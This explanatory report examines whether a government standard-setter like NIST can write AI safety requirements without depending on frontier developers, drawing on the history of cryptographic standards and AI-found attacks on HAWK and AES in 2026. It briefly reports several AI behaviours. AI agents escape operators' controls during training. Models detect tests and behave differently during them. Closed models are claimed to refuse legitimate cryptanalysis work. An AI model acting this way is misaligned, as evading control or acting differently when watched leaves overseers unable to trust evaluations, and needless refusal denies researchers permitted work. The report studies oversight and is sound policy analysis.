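# Who holds the expertise in cryptography and in frontier AI, and whether government can write AI safety requirements without depending on the developers

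## What a standard-setter needs to know

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the United States government's measurement and standards agency. It employs scientists and engineers rather than inspectors, and it generally cannot give orders to private companies. Its influence comes from the documents it publishes. Federal agencies must follow some of them, and companies and foreign governments adopt many by choice. The Medicare agency CMS says in *Federal DevSecOps guidance* that for decades NIST's own teams drafted its security guidance before seeking public comment, and that after a 2021 executive order NIST began to involve industry earlier.

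Much of the world relies on NIST for standards in cryptography, the use of mathematics to keep data secret and to prove where it came from. A cryptographic standard specifies an algorithm precisely enough that two firms that have never dealt with each other can build compatible products, and it gives users some reason to think the algorithm will withstand attacks. Federal Information Processing Standard 186, for instance, covers digital signatures. A signer uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a short string from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the string against the message, and nobody without the private key should be able to produce a valid string for a new message.

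An AI safety requirement is something a developer must do, show or achieve so that its model does not cause some harm. It may be voluntary or binding. "Developer" here means a company that trains frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. NIST has already written voluntary requirements, such as the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines against the deliberate misuse of models for purposes including weapons and cyberattacks. One recommendation is that a developer that relies on keeping a model secret should adjust or halt further development when it learns that the risk of theft has increased, until that risk is under control.

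The AI Safety Institute, NIST's centre for testing AI models, has changed its name twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stayed within NIST, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), a White House executive order of 29 September, directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and that autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, so the term's scope is unchanged for now.

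The centre has modest powers. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards, and leads unclassified tests of what models can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It has still had real access to models. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. In October 2026 the centre and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

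### Four tasks

Suppose officials worry that a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon. To turn that worry into a requirement, someone has to name the risk, set a threshold, choose a test and judge the result. These tasks call for different knowledge, and a person who is good at one may be of little use for the next.

A standard-setter needs to specify a risk in more detail than "bioweapons". The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to draw up a "threat profile" before training, describing who might misuse the model, what steps lead to the harm, which of those steps the model would help with, and what harm would follow. It also advised them to count only the risk the model adds beyond what the same person could do with a search engine or an older model. Specifying the risk for a digital signature is quick because the risk is forgery, and cryptographers have long agreed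 on what counts as forgery.

A threshold is the level at which some action is required, such as delaying a release or adding a stronger safeguard. Cryptographers can often state theirs as an amount of work, such as requiring a forger to perform around 2^128 operations, which is far beyond any computer. No such unit exists for a model that gives advice on biology. In its draft, the institute left most of the work of setting thresholds to the developers, who were to weigh each risk against their own organisation's risk tolerance. That may have been sensible for voluntary guidance issued at an early stage, but it means that two developers could follow the same advice, find the same danger, and stop at different points.

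Once a threshold is set, somebody must find a test that gives evidence of whether a model has reached it. The institute suggested starting with cheap automated tests and moving to more expensive ones if the first results were unclear or alarming, because a model that cannot answer textbook virology questions is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, while one that can may or may not be. Testers cannot ask anyone to build a real weapon, so they use a harmless stand-in, which the institute advised should be at least as easy as the harmful task. Failure at the stand-in is then some evidence that the harmful task is out of reach, which it would not be if the stand-in were harder.

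The craft of evaluating AI is young. Early in 2026, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". In November, it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) that it was seeking comments on another draft, about how to measure uplift, which is how much more people can achieve with a model's help.

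Judging the result is a separate skill, and even a simple score can mislead. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is an estimate for the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%. If the questions are a random sample of the problems that matter, the standard error for the wider population is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), about 4.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 61% to 79%. An official who set a threshold of 75% could not tell from this result whether the model's generalized accuracy meets it.

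Statistics will not settle every question about the score. The score means less if the test questions were in the training data, or if the testers tried less hard to draw out the model's abilities than a determined attacker would. The institute warned evaluators about both problems.

### Two kinds of expertise

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), by the sociologists Collins and Evans, distinguishes two kinds of expertise, which helps to sort these tasks. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as training a model or breaking a cipher. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss the field competently with those who do the work, without doing it oneself. It is more than general knowledge picked up from reading. Collins, for example, spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves and learned to discuss their physics without becoming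 a physicist.

Neither kind of expertise requires a diploma. Collins and Evans re-examined Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, whose hills received fallout from Chernobyl. The farmers knew things about their land and flocks that government scientists needed but did not know. A standard-setter (a public body that writes technical requirements) can go wrong in the same way if it assumes that the people with the most impressive AI credentials know everything worth knowing about a risk.

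Identifying a misuse risk requires contributory expertise in the harm and interactional expertise in AI. A virologist, for example, knows which steps in growing a pathogen defeat amateurs. To learn which of those steps a model could make easier, she has to talk to people who build models, but she doesn't have to train one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute observed that knowledge about some of these threats may be closely guarded and that developers may lack it, so a government with its own weapons specialists may well know more than they do. Developers may have the advantage with risks that come from the model's own behavior, because if an agent evades its operator's controls during training, the people running the training are likely to see it first.

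Interactional expertise in both fields will probably do for the technical part of setting a threshold. Someone has to turn "an amateur could do serious damage" into a level of performance that a test can detect, and for that they must understand both the virologist and the model builder. The rest of the task is deciding how much danger other people should bear, which is not a matter of expertise. Collins and Evans wanted to separate expertise from political rights in technical decisions, and the two are easy to confuse when setting thresholds. A developer may know better than anyone what its model can do, but that knowledge doesn't by itself give it any special standing to decide how much danger is acceptable.

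Choosing a test takes contributory expertise in testing models rather than in training them. The institute advised evaluators to get a model's best performance by adjusting the prompts, the surrounding software and even the model's training, and nobody learns to do that from conversation alone. The staff that CAISI sought in December 2025 are consistent with this. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists people ranging from software engineers and AI research scientists to biosecurity experts and measurement specialists.

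Judging the result requires contributory expertise in testing and statistics. It also requires facts that expertise cannot supply, such as what data went into the model and how it behaved earlier in training. The institute says initial developers have "the most insight" into a model's design, development and baseline capabilities. Even an excellent outside judge may therefore lack necessary information, so hiring good experts solves only part of a standard-setter's problem.

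Interactional expertise can create its own difficulty, which is easy to overlook because this kind of expertise seems less demanding to acquire. An official acquires it by spending a long time with the people who do the work. If nearly all of them work for the companies that a requirement would bind, the official learns the language of the field from the companies' staff and may also adopt their view of which risks are serious.

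### When advice becomes dependence

A standard-setter can still ask developers for advice, provided it could cope if the advice were bad. Public bodies routinely consult experts with a stake in the outcome, and they would write worse rules if they did not.

NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a panel of outside advisers, reviewed how NIST had come to include a suspect random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, in one of its standards. NIST had been advised by the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications but also intercepts foreign ones, and so could have an interest in a weak standard. The committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), concluded that NIST could seek the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted".

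NIST could meet the committee's rule either by doing the assessment itself or by engaging the cryptographic community while it developed and reviewed a standard. The committee urged NIST to strengthen both approaches by hiring more technical staff and involving more academics and other outside experts. It also asked NIST's managers to seek changes to the agency's required dealings with the NSA wherever these hindered independent work.

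A standard-setter is dependent, then, if it cannot assess an interested party's advice and reject it when warranted. How often it follows the advice does not matter. A body can accept every suggestion a developer makes and remain independent, provided it checked each one and found it sound. Rejecting half the suggestions would not make a body independent if it had no good way to tell which ones to reject.

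The committee's inquiry shows how a public body can safely take advice from people with an interest in the outcome. Of the seven experts it consulted, three worked for Google, Microsoft and Visa respectively, which all had a stake in cryptographic standards. The others included the academic cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel. Federal law did not let the seven write a consensus report, so each filed separate findings, and the committee published them all. If one of them had slanted the advice to suit an employer, the others would have had the expertise to notice, and readers could have compared the findings.

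The rule was about one government agency advising another, and applying it to advice from an AI developer takes some care. The developer's interest is commercial and mostly visible, which should make bad advice easier to suspect, but rejecting that advice could be harder. A testing centre that sees models only by voluntary agreement has to consider whether a developer will keep cooperating after being overruled. To be able to reject advice, a standard-setter therefore needs some freedom to act as well as knowledge.

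In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that oversight requires an overseer who can independently evaluate the system, and that frontier AI makes this difficult because recent models can detect a test and behave differently during it. On his view, even full access to a model's parameters and training records does not remove the problem. His evidence is limited, since he compared six arrangements and rated them all himself, and he offers the patterns he found as hypotheses. But if he is right about the models, the developers advising the standard-setter cannot fully assess their own systems either.

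Dependence is different from capture, in which a public body bends its decisions towards the interests of those it oversees. Either can occur without the other. An agency with no expertise might get good advice from an honest developer for years, and an agency full of experts might issue a rule it knows is too weak because of political pressure. Still, dependence makes capture harder to detect. NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and also tasks it with guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Neither role proves that anyone has bent CAISI's judgement, but they give outsiders a reason to ask whether anyone has.

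An AI safety requirement should be credible, meaning that informed outsiders have reason to believe it reduces the risk it addresses and was not shaped to suit the developers it binds. A standard-setter that depends on the developers could still produce a good requirement, through luck or the developers' good faith, but outsiders would have trouble telling it from a bad one.

### Three views

There are three main views on whether a government body can write credible requirements for frontier AI without depending on the developers. They differ over who should catch mistaken or self-serving advice from a developer.

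One view is that developers should help write the requirements because they know the models best. NIST moved in this direction in February 2026, when it set out to promote "industry-led" standards for AI agents, as Executive Gov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reported. A second view is that government should build enough expertise of its own to check what developers tell it. The think tank CNAS (2025) took a similar approach, calling AI risk management "a public problem in private hands" and listing the capacities that government needs. The third view is that developers should have to prove to outsiders that their models are safe. This could work only if those outsiders had sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources, as IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* recommended.

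## How expertise in cryptography became public

In 2014, NIST's advisers told it that the cryptographic community could help it assess the NSA's advice. That community barely existed in the early 1970s, when most people who knew how to attack a serious cipher worked for intelligence agencies, a few worked at IBM, and neither group published what it knew.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST in 1988) invited designs for a cipher to protect unclassified data. The first response was disappointing. IBM had been working on ciphers for several years, and in 1977 a revised version of one became the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

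DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit key. In every round, eight small lookup tables, the S-boxes, each replace six bits with four. The rest of the cipher only copies, moves and adds bits. An attacker could describe those operations with equations that are easy to solve, so the cipher's strength depends on the S-boxes. IBM settled the key length and the S-boxes in consultation with the NSA. The S-boxes changed during that process, and nobody explained why. Critics suspected that the NSA wanted a key short enough to find by trying every possible key, and that it had hidden a weakness in the S-boxes.

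They were largely right about the key. The National Security Archive, a non-profit group, later obtained parts of an internal NSA history through declassification requests. According to that history, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys, so the compromise reduced the number to search by a factor of 256. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford estimated that a machine costing $20 million could try every key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a key-search machine for less than $250,000, and it found a key in under three days.

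The critics were wrong about the S-boxes, which the designers had chosen to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack that nobody had yet published. The attacker has the victim encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a few chosen bits, then follows the difference through the cipher's rounds. The cipher adds the same key bits to both messages, so they cancel out of the difference. The attacker can therefore follow the difference without knowing the key, and only the S-boxes make its path uncertain.

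An S-box has 64 possible inputs, which form 32 pairs for any given difference. If the S-box were linear, all 32 pairs would produce the same output difference, which the attacker could predict with certainty. IBM allowed no more than eight of the 32 pairs to share an output difference. The attacker's guess is then right at most a quarter of the time for each S-box that the difference reaches, and the probabilities multiply from round to round. The best pattern that open researchers found covers two rounds and holds about once in 234 tries. Repeating it six times succeeds about once in 2^47 tries, so the attacker needs on the order of 140 trillion chosen messages, which is far too many to be practical.

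Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli academics, published differential cryptanalysis in 1990 and extended it to all sixteen rounds of DES within two years. They found that DES resisted it much better than many close variants did. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, wrote that his team had known the method by 1974. IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the design of the S-boxes would have revealed the method. It was therefore known in secret at least sixteen years before it was published, and the NSA may have known it even earlier than IBM.

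The NSA's involvement left DES with a weaker key, while the S-boxes were stronger than outsiders had reason to expect. Outsiders could object to the key length at once, because counting keys takes only arithmetic. Judging the S-boxes required a theory they did not have until 1990. Until then, they could not establish whether the S-boxes were sound, and the Bureau had no independent community that could do so for it.

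### An open research field

Diffie and Hellman had already opened a branch of cryptography that researchers outside government could work on. Their 1976 paper *New Directions in Cryptography* showed how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a public-key system whose security is tied to the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Mathematicians could work on factoring without a security clearance or access to intercepted messages.

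Secret research was ahead here too, though by less. Clifford Cocks, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had found essentially the same system in 1973, four years before researchers working in the open found it independently. GCHQ did not disclose his work until 1997.

The growth of open research alarmed the NSA. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that researchers who presented cryptographic work to foreigners might be breaking arms export law. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and lifted it after protests. The NSA and researchers then agreed that researchers could voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. Researchers held the first annual CRYPTO conference in Santa Barbara in 1981 and founded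 the International Association for Cryptologic Research the following year. The dispute over exports continued in 1995, when Daniel J. Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. The government loosened its export rules substantially in 2000.

By then researchers who published openly had surpassed the designers of DES. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that the S-boxes do not resist especially well. A year later he used it to recover a DES key in about fifty days with twelve workstations.

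NIST replaced DES through an open competition. Fifteen designs entered, and two Belgians designed the one adopted in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). NIST chose SHA-3, a hash function that condenses a file into a short fingerprint, in the same way. In December 2016 it began a similar process for post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms that should withstand attack by a large quantum computer. After three rounds it selected one design for establishing keys and three for signatures. The table gives the designers' employers at about the time they submitted their work.

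| Standard | Original design | Employers of the designers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Rijndael, by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen | Proton World International, KU Leuven | Belgium |
| SHA-3 | Keccak, by Guido Bertoni, Joan Daemen, Michaël Peeters and Gilles Van Assche | STMicroelectronics, NXP Semiconductors | Belgium, Italy |
| ML-KEM (keys) | Kyber, by a team of ten | ARM, IBM, NXP, SRI International, CWI Amsterdam, ENS Lyon, Radboud University, Ruhr University Bochum, University of Waterloo | Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Netherlands, Switzerland, US |
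| ML-DSA (signatures) | Dilithium, by a team that overlapped with Kyber's | IBM, SRI International, CWI Amsterdam, ENS Lyon, Radboud University, Ruhr University Bochum | France, Germany, Netherlands, Switzerland, US |
| SLH-DSA (signatures) | SPHINCS+, by a team of fifteen | Cisco, genua, Eindhoven University of Technology, Graz University of Technology, Radboud University, University of Illinois at Chicago, and others | Austria, Germany, Netherlands, US, and others |
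| FN-DSA (signatures, in preparation) | Falcon, by a team of ten | IBM, NCC Group, OnBoard Security, Thales, Brown University, University of Rennes | France, Switzerland, US, and others |

All four designers of SHA-3 worked for chip manufacturers, and most of the Falcon team worked for companies too. Expertise in cryptography can therefore be public without being academic. IBM employed designers of both DES and ML-KEM. In the 1970s its staff kept a powerful attack secret, whereas the IBM researchers on the ML-KEM team published their design and the reasons for it, so specialists at other firms and universities could look for mistakes. Between the two designs, knowledge that had been secret and held by few people was published and spread across many employers and countries. The competitions helped to keep it public and widely held, and after the controversy over Dual_EC, a suspect random number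 generator, NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology urged NIST to use competitions where appropriate.

### How outsiders break a candidate

Outsiders broke two candidates in the post-quantum process in 2022. Rainbow was a finalist among the signature schemes when Ward Beullens, an IBM researcher in Zurich who had not helped design it, published an attack in February. His attack recovered a private key for the smallest proposed version in about 53 hours on a laptop. That summer, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke SIKE, a method of establishing keys that NIST had just advanced to a fourth round. Their program broke the smallest proposed version in 62 minutes on a single processor core. Other researchers then took 11 seconds to break the largest version, which the designers had meant to withstand 2^256 operations.

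Neither attack required help from the designers. NIST posts each candidate's full specification and its submitters' names, and publishes the relevant comments in full. An outsider can find flaws by reading these documents carefully, without any other information. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, refuted one security claim for the signature candidate HAWK by comparing it with the specified procedure for checking signatures. The claim concerned attackers who can choose their own public keys, but the procedure barely checks whether a public key is valid.

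The work also costs little. Castryck and Decru needed only an ordinary computer and a 1997 theorem that few cryptographers had thought relevant. A good break also earns a young researcher a reputation, and Microsoft had offered $50,000 for solving a small version of SIKE. NIST encourages attacks too. Late in 2025, its staff member Yi-Kai Liu (2025) used *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* to ask the public mailing list for more attempts at cryptanalysis (the search for ways to break an algorithm) and for errors in the candidates' security proofs.

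Bernstein, who later organised a cipher competition of his own, has doubts about how much risk this scrutiny removes. Attacks can take years to develop, and an algorithm that nobody has publicly broken may have been weak all along. The hash function MD5 appeared in 1992, and researchers first published a break twelve years later. The Flame malware later used a variant of the attack that was new to open researchers, which suggests that its makers had capable cryptanalysts who did not publish. The 2011 method behind SIKE also went more than a decade without a serious break.

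Bernstein illustrates the problem with invented figures. Suppose researchers propose 1,000 algorithms, break 100 within three years, and break ten more over the next twelve years. A competition that picks at random from the 900 algorithms still unbroken after three years has at least a 10 in 900 chance, about 1.1%, of choosing a weak one. The chance could be higher, since some weaknesses may stay hidden for longer. A risk of this size should concern cryptographers who worry about events with a probability of 2^-64.

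Bernstein also points out that few people are able and willing to do this work. A competition attracts their attention, but it also produces many new designs that need it, and it isn't obvious that each design gets more than it would have otherwise. Academics earn credit for fast new designs as well as for attacks, which pushes competitions towards algorithms with thin safety margins. Bernstein says he can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without competitions, and he doesn't conclude that competitions are a bad idea. But his argument does limit what anyone can infer from openness, because publishing a specification allows outsiders to attack it without ensuring that anyone spends the time to do so.

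### Attacks found by AI in 2026

AI models may now be able to supply some of that time. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released two papers on attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had found with limited human help. Zygimantas Straznickas and Stephen Weis wrote the paper on HAWK, and Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini wrote the one on AES.

HAWK was a plausible future standard. NIST had moved it to the third round of a contest for additional signature schemes that May. In *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a participant quotes NIST's accompanying warning that HAWK's security assumptions were relatively new and needed better understanding. These assumptions concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A HAWK public key describes a grid in a way that hides how it lines up with a simpler one, and anyone who can line the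 two up can forge signatures.

Two researchers, van Gent and Pulles, proved in 2025 that a further symmetry in the grid would roughly halve the dimension of the problem an attacker must solve. They knew of no such symmetry in HAWK, but the model found one. Because the work grows exponentially with the dimension, this makes an attack much easier. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the paper reduces the work of recovering a key for HAWK-512, one of the proposed versions, from 2^150 operations to at most 2^108, or about 2^81 under an estimate more favorable to the attacker. All of these remain infeasible. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's program recovers a key for HAWK-256, a smaller version that the designers had offered as a challenge, in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

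The HAWK designers had received the attack in June and helped verify it. When Weis posted it to NIST's mailing list, an outside cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the post, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). NIST's role was to record the withdrawal on its status page (*From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES*, 2026). The designers could have doubled the key size instead, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency.

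The AES result is less important. The attack is on a seven-round version of AES with a 128-bit key, which researchers study to measure the safety margin of the full ten-round cipher. It requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which will never happen. The model found a way to avoid guessing one byte of the key, and Anthropic describes the attack as 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, from 2013. That figure doesn't count the messages required. In a version of the attack that balances time against messages, the complexity falls from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5.

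Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that each result cost roughly $100,000 in model usage charges, not including staff. The person who supervised the HAWK work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and gave the model mostly organisational advice over about 60 hours. The model took about a week on the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct.

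Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expects checking of this kind to hold the field back. In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), he writes that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers a key. The AES attack takes too much computation to run, so people have to check the argument on paper, and models are even better at producing plausible false results than real ones. Computer-checked proofs help, but an expert still has to confirm that the computer checked the right theorem. If Green is right, AI will add attackers to the field faster than it adds reviewers, and the shortage Bernstein described will shift from finding attacks to judging them.

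### Who owns the models

The two results came from Mythos, an Anthropic model that most cryptographers could not use. Green said he had neither Mythos nor $100,000 to spend. Breaking Rainbow and SIKE had required only a laptop. If the best attacks come to depend on closed models and large budgets, some of the conditions that let outsiders contribute will weaken, even though the specifications remain public.

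A second episode that autumn gave more reason for concern. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that an unreleased Claude model had helped to find. One described a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm is faster than earlier methods at very large sizes, but far slower than known attacks at the sizes in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*. The group advised organisations to continue moving to the standards. It also asked NIST to prioritise standardising more varied designs, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition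 Amid Anthropic Rumors* reported.

Anthropic had shown the results to several members of the panel two weeks earlier and had sent drafts to the US government. Speculation about a broken standard spread over the weekend before publication, and Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, posted that major cryptocurrencies were safe. He later asked why Anthropic had left that reassurance to "random folks like me", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Sharing a possible break privately first is good practice because it gives people time to repair their systems. But for those two weeks, Anthropic and the people it had chosen knew something about two federal standards that other specialists didn't. IBM's silence about DES had a similar effect, though it lasted sixteen years.

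The evidence does not yet show that leading cryptanalysis has moved into AI companies. The HAWK attack depended on the theorem of van Gent and Pulles, and the AES attack extended a line of published work about 18 years old. Other people also got results with other models. Hengyi Luo posted a separate, weaker attack on HAWK, produced by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with little guidance, and Markku-Juhani Saarinen reported AI-assisted progress against challenge keys for McEliece, a much older encryption scheme. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reported that models found a previously unknown attack on the cipher SpoC and an error in a published security proof while working on CryptanalysisBench, a set of test problems that Anthropic released with academics in Zurich, Tel Aviv and Berlin. These results show that outsiders can still contribute, but not that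 their tools are as good as Anthropic's.

*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "open oracle", a public infrastructure for AI cryptanalysis that anyone could inspect. It would run on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The proposal builds on Auguste Kerckhoffs's old rule that a secret design is no reason to trust a cipher. The team, mostly from Tsinghua University in Beijing, applies that rule to the tools that look for weaknesses. It also argues that closed models often refuse legitimate work on attacks, and that other researchers cannot properly reproduce a result if the company can change or withdraw the model behind it. The team fears that attackers will gain more than defenders unless both have similar tools, because a new standard takes five to ten years and an automated attack can spread at once.

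Liu and colleagues' evidence is thirteen practical attacks on weakened forms of AES and of Keccak, the design behind SHA-3. In one, they found two messages with the same 160-bit fingerprint under six rounds of Keccak, solving a public challenge that had gone unsolved for fifteen years. SHA-3 itself uses 24 rounds and is not affected. Anyone can check the two messages in milliseconds without knowing how the team found them. The team put the cost of using the models for all thirteen results at under $1,000, excluding the computing needed to carry out the attacks.

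This evidence calls for caution. The team used proprietary models as well as open-weight ones, which tend to trail the best closed models, so we can't tell from the total what open-weight models could have done alone. Team member Xiaoyun Wang led the public break of MD5, and a group with her experience is better placed than most to choose targets and notice mistakes. Still, a university department could afford $1,000, and the team has released its software.

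NIST can still have outsiders check an attack reported by an AI company, because they can run a program or read a proof without using the model that produced it. It has no comparable way to learn which attacks the company has found but not published, or which algorithms the company's models have never examined. Hours before the November papers appeared, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI, NIST and other agencies on whether advanced models could break encryption, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

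## Where knowledge about frontier AI sits

An outsider with a cipher's specification can work out everything the cipher does, but nobody has an equivalent document for a frontier AI model. The model is a huge file of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusted gradually until the output suited the people training it. How much an outsider can learn about the model depends on whether they have that file and the records of its training, or only an account on the developer's website.

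A standard-setter would need several kinds of knowledge about such models, and they are in different hands.

| Kind of knowledge | Who has it | What reaches outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and data | The developer | Very little for most leading models |
| Results of internal evaluations | The developer | The results it chooses to publish, usually at release |
| Unreleased models and their internal use | The developer | Confidential summaries for some regulators |
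| Design of safeguards | The developer | A general description, and whatever people learn by attacking the product |
| Records of incidents and misuse | Mostly the developer, sometimes the victim | Company reports, and notices that some laws require |
| Methods of evaluation | Developers, universities, testing firms, government institutes | Many published methods and test sets |
| Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside | Developers, and anyone who studies open-weight models | Published research |
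| Biological, chemical and cyber threats | Governments, specialist laboratories, security firms | Published science, without the most sensitive parts |

Developers know far more than anyone else about their own models. They have no such lead in testing methods, and they may know less than governments about weapons. Their lead in interpretability is somewhere in between, because researchers need a model's parameters to study what happens inside it. A university group can do this with an open-weight model, but only the developer's staff and people they give access to can do it with a closed one.

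### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI companies on what they had made public about their flagship models, with one point for each of 100 items they satisfied. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. The team had made several items harder to satisfy (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, project website), which may explain some of the fall.

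Thirty-four of the items concern how a company made its model, including the data, computing power and training methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of those 34 points, while IBM earned all 34.

OpenAI and Anthropic did much better on risk. Each earned 60% of the points for describing and testing risks, and 80% of the points for the safeguards it had trained into its model. An outsider can therefore read which dangers they looked for and roughly what they did about them. But none of the thirteen companies published what others would need to rerun its tests of those safeguards. Nor did any adequately disclose how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so an outsider cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

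The index covers models that companies offered in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and the companies have since replaced them. Anthropic and five other companies did not submit reports, so the researchers gathered the information themselves and may have missed some, although every company could correct its draft scores. The index also counts only public information, so a developer that publishes nothing about a test could still give CAISSI the full results.

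Misuse is especially hard to see from outside the company. A developer's logs record what customers asked for and what the safeguards stopped, and nobody else has a comparable record. On average, the companies earned 43% of the points for what they disclosed about monitoring their models after release, and xAI earned none. Even the developer's record is incomplete, because what people do with open-weight models on their own computers doesn't appear in anyone's logs.

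### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use its most capable model for months without releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls this "internal deployment", the use of a model only within the organisation that built it.

The internal version of a model can differ a lot from the public one. For research, developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also let a model read private code, launch training runs or direct other models. Some of this is sensible, because the users are employees whom the company can identify, and researchers can't measure a dangerous ability in a model that refuses to show it. But a tester who has examined only the public chatbot knows little about the internal system, even if both come from the same underlying model.

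When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. An internal model attracts none of this attention, so regulators learn only what the company chooses to disclose or the law makes it disclose. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found that the law did not make it disclose much:

- In California, developers must send the state quarterly summaries of their internal use and its risks, but not the evaluation data behind them. They have 15 days to report a serious incident. Nobody independent verifies the summaries.
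- New York's law is similar, with 72 hours to report an incident. Developers must also register, so officials will know who they are but not which models they use internally.
- In the European Union, a developer owes officials a detailed report when it puts a model on the market. For a model it keeps to itself, the main document is its general safety framework.
- A federal bill would let officials demand code, data and parameters, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

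Both state laws cover models that a company uses "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. A quarterly summary may also describe a system that has already changed, because staff can retrain an internal model and connect it to new systems at any time, without the fixed versions that customers expect.

A requirement that applies only at release therefore comes late, because by then the developer's staff may have relied on the model for months, including to build its successor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Claude plays a very active part in designing the next Claude.

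### People and computing power

University researchers helped design most of NIST's post-quantum standards, but they now build few leading AI models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while universities produced one on their own and five with companies. The list isn't a census, because it includes only models chosen for technical advances, historical importance or citations. It is also a poor guide to who understands the models, since it would not include a professor who found a way around their safeguards but built none of them.

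Trained people are less concentrated. In 2024, 442 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in companies (288), universities (145) or government (nine), according to survey figures in the same Stanford HAI report. The companies' share was 65%, down from 77% in 2022, which doesn't suggest a growing movement out of universities. But the survey covers only what people do straight after a doctorate. It leaves out professors who later move to a company, engineers without a doctorate, and everyone who trained elsewhere.

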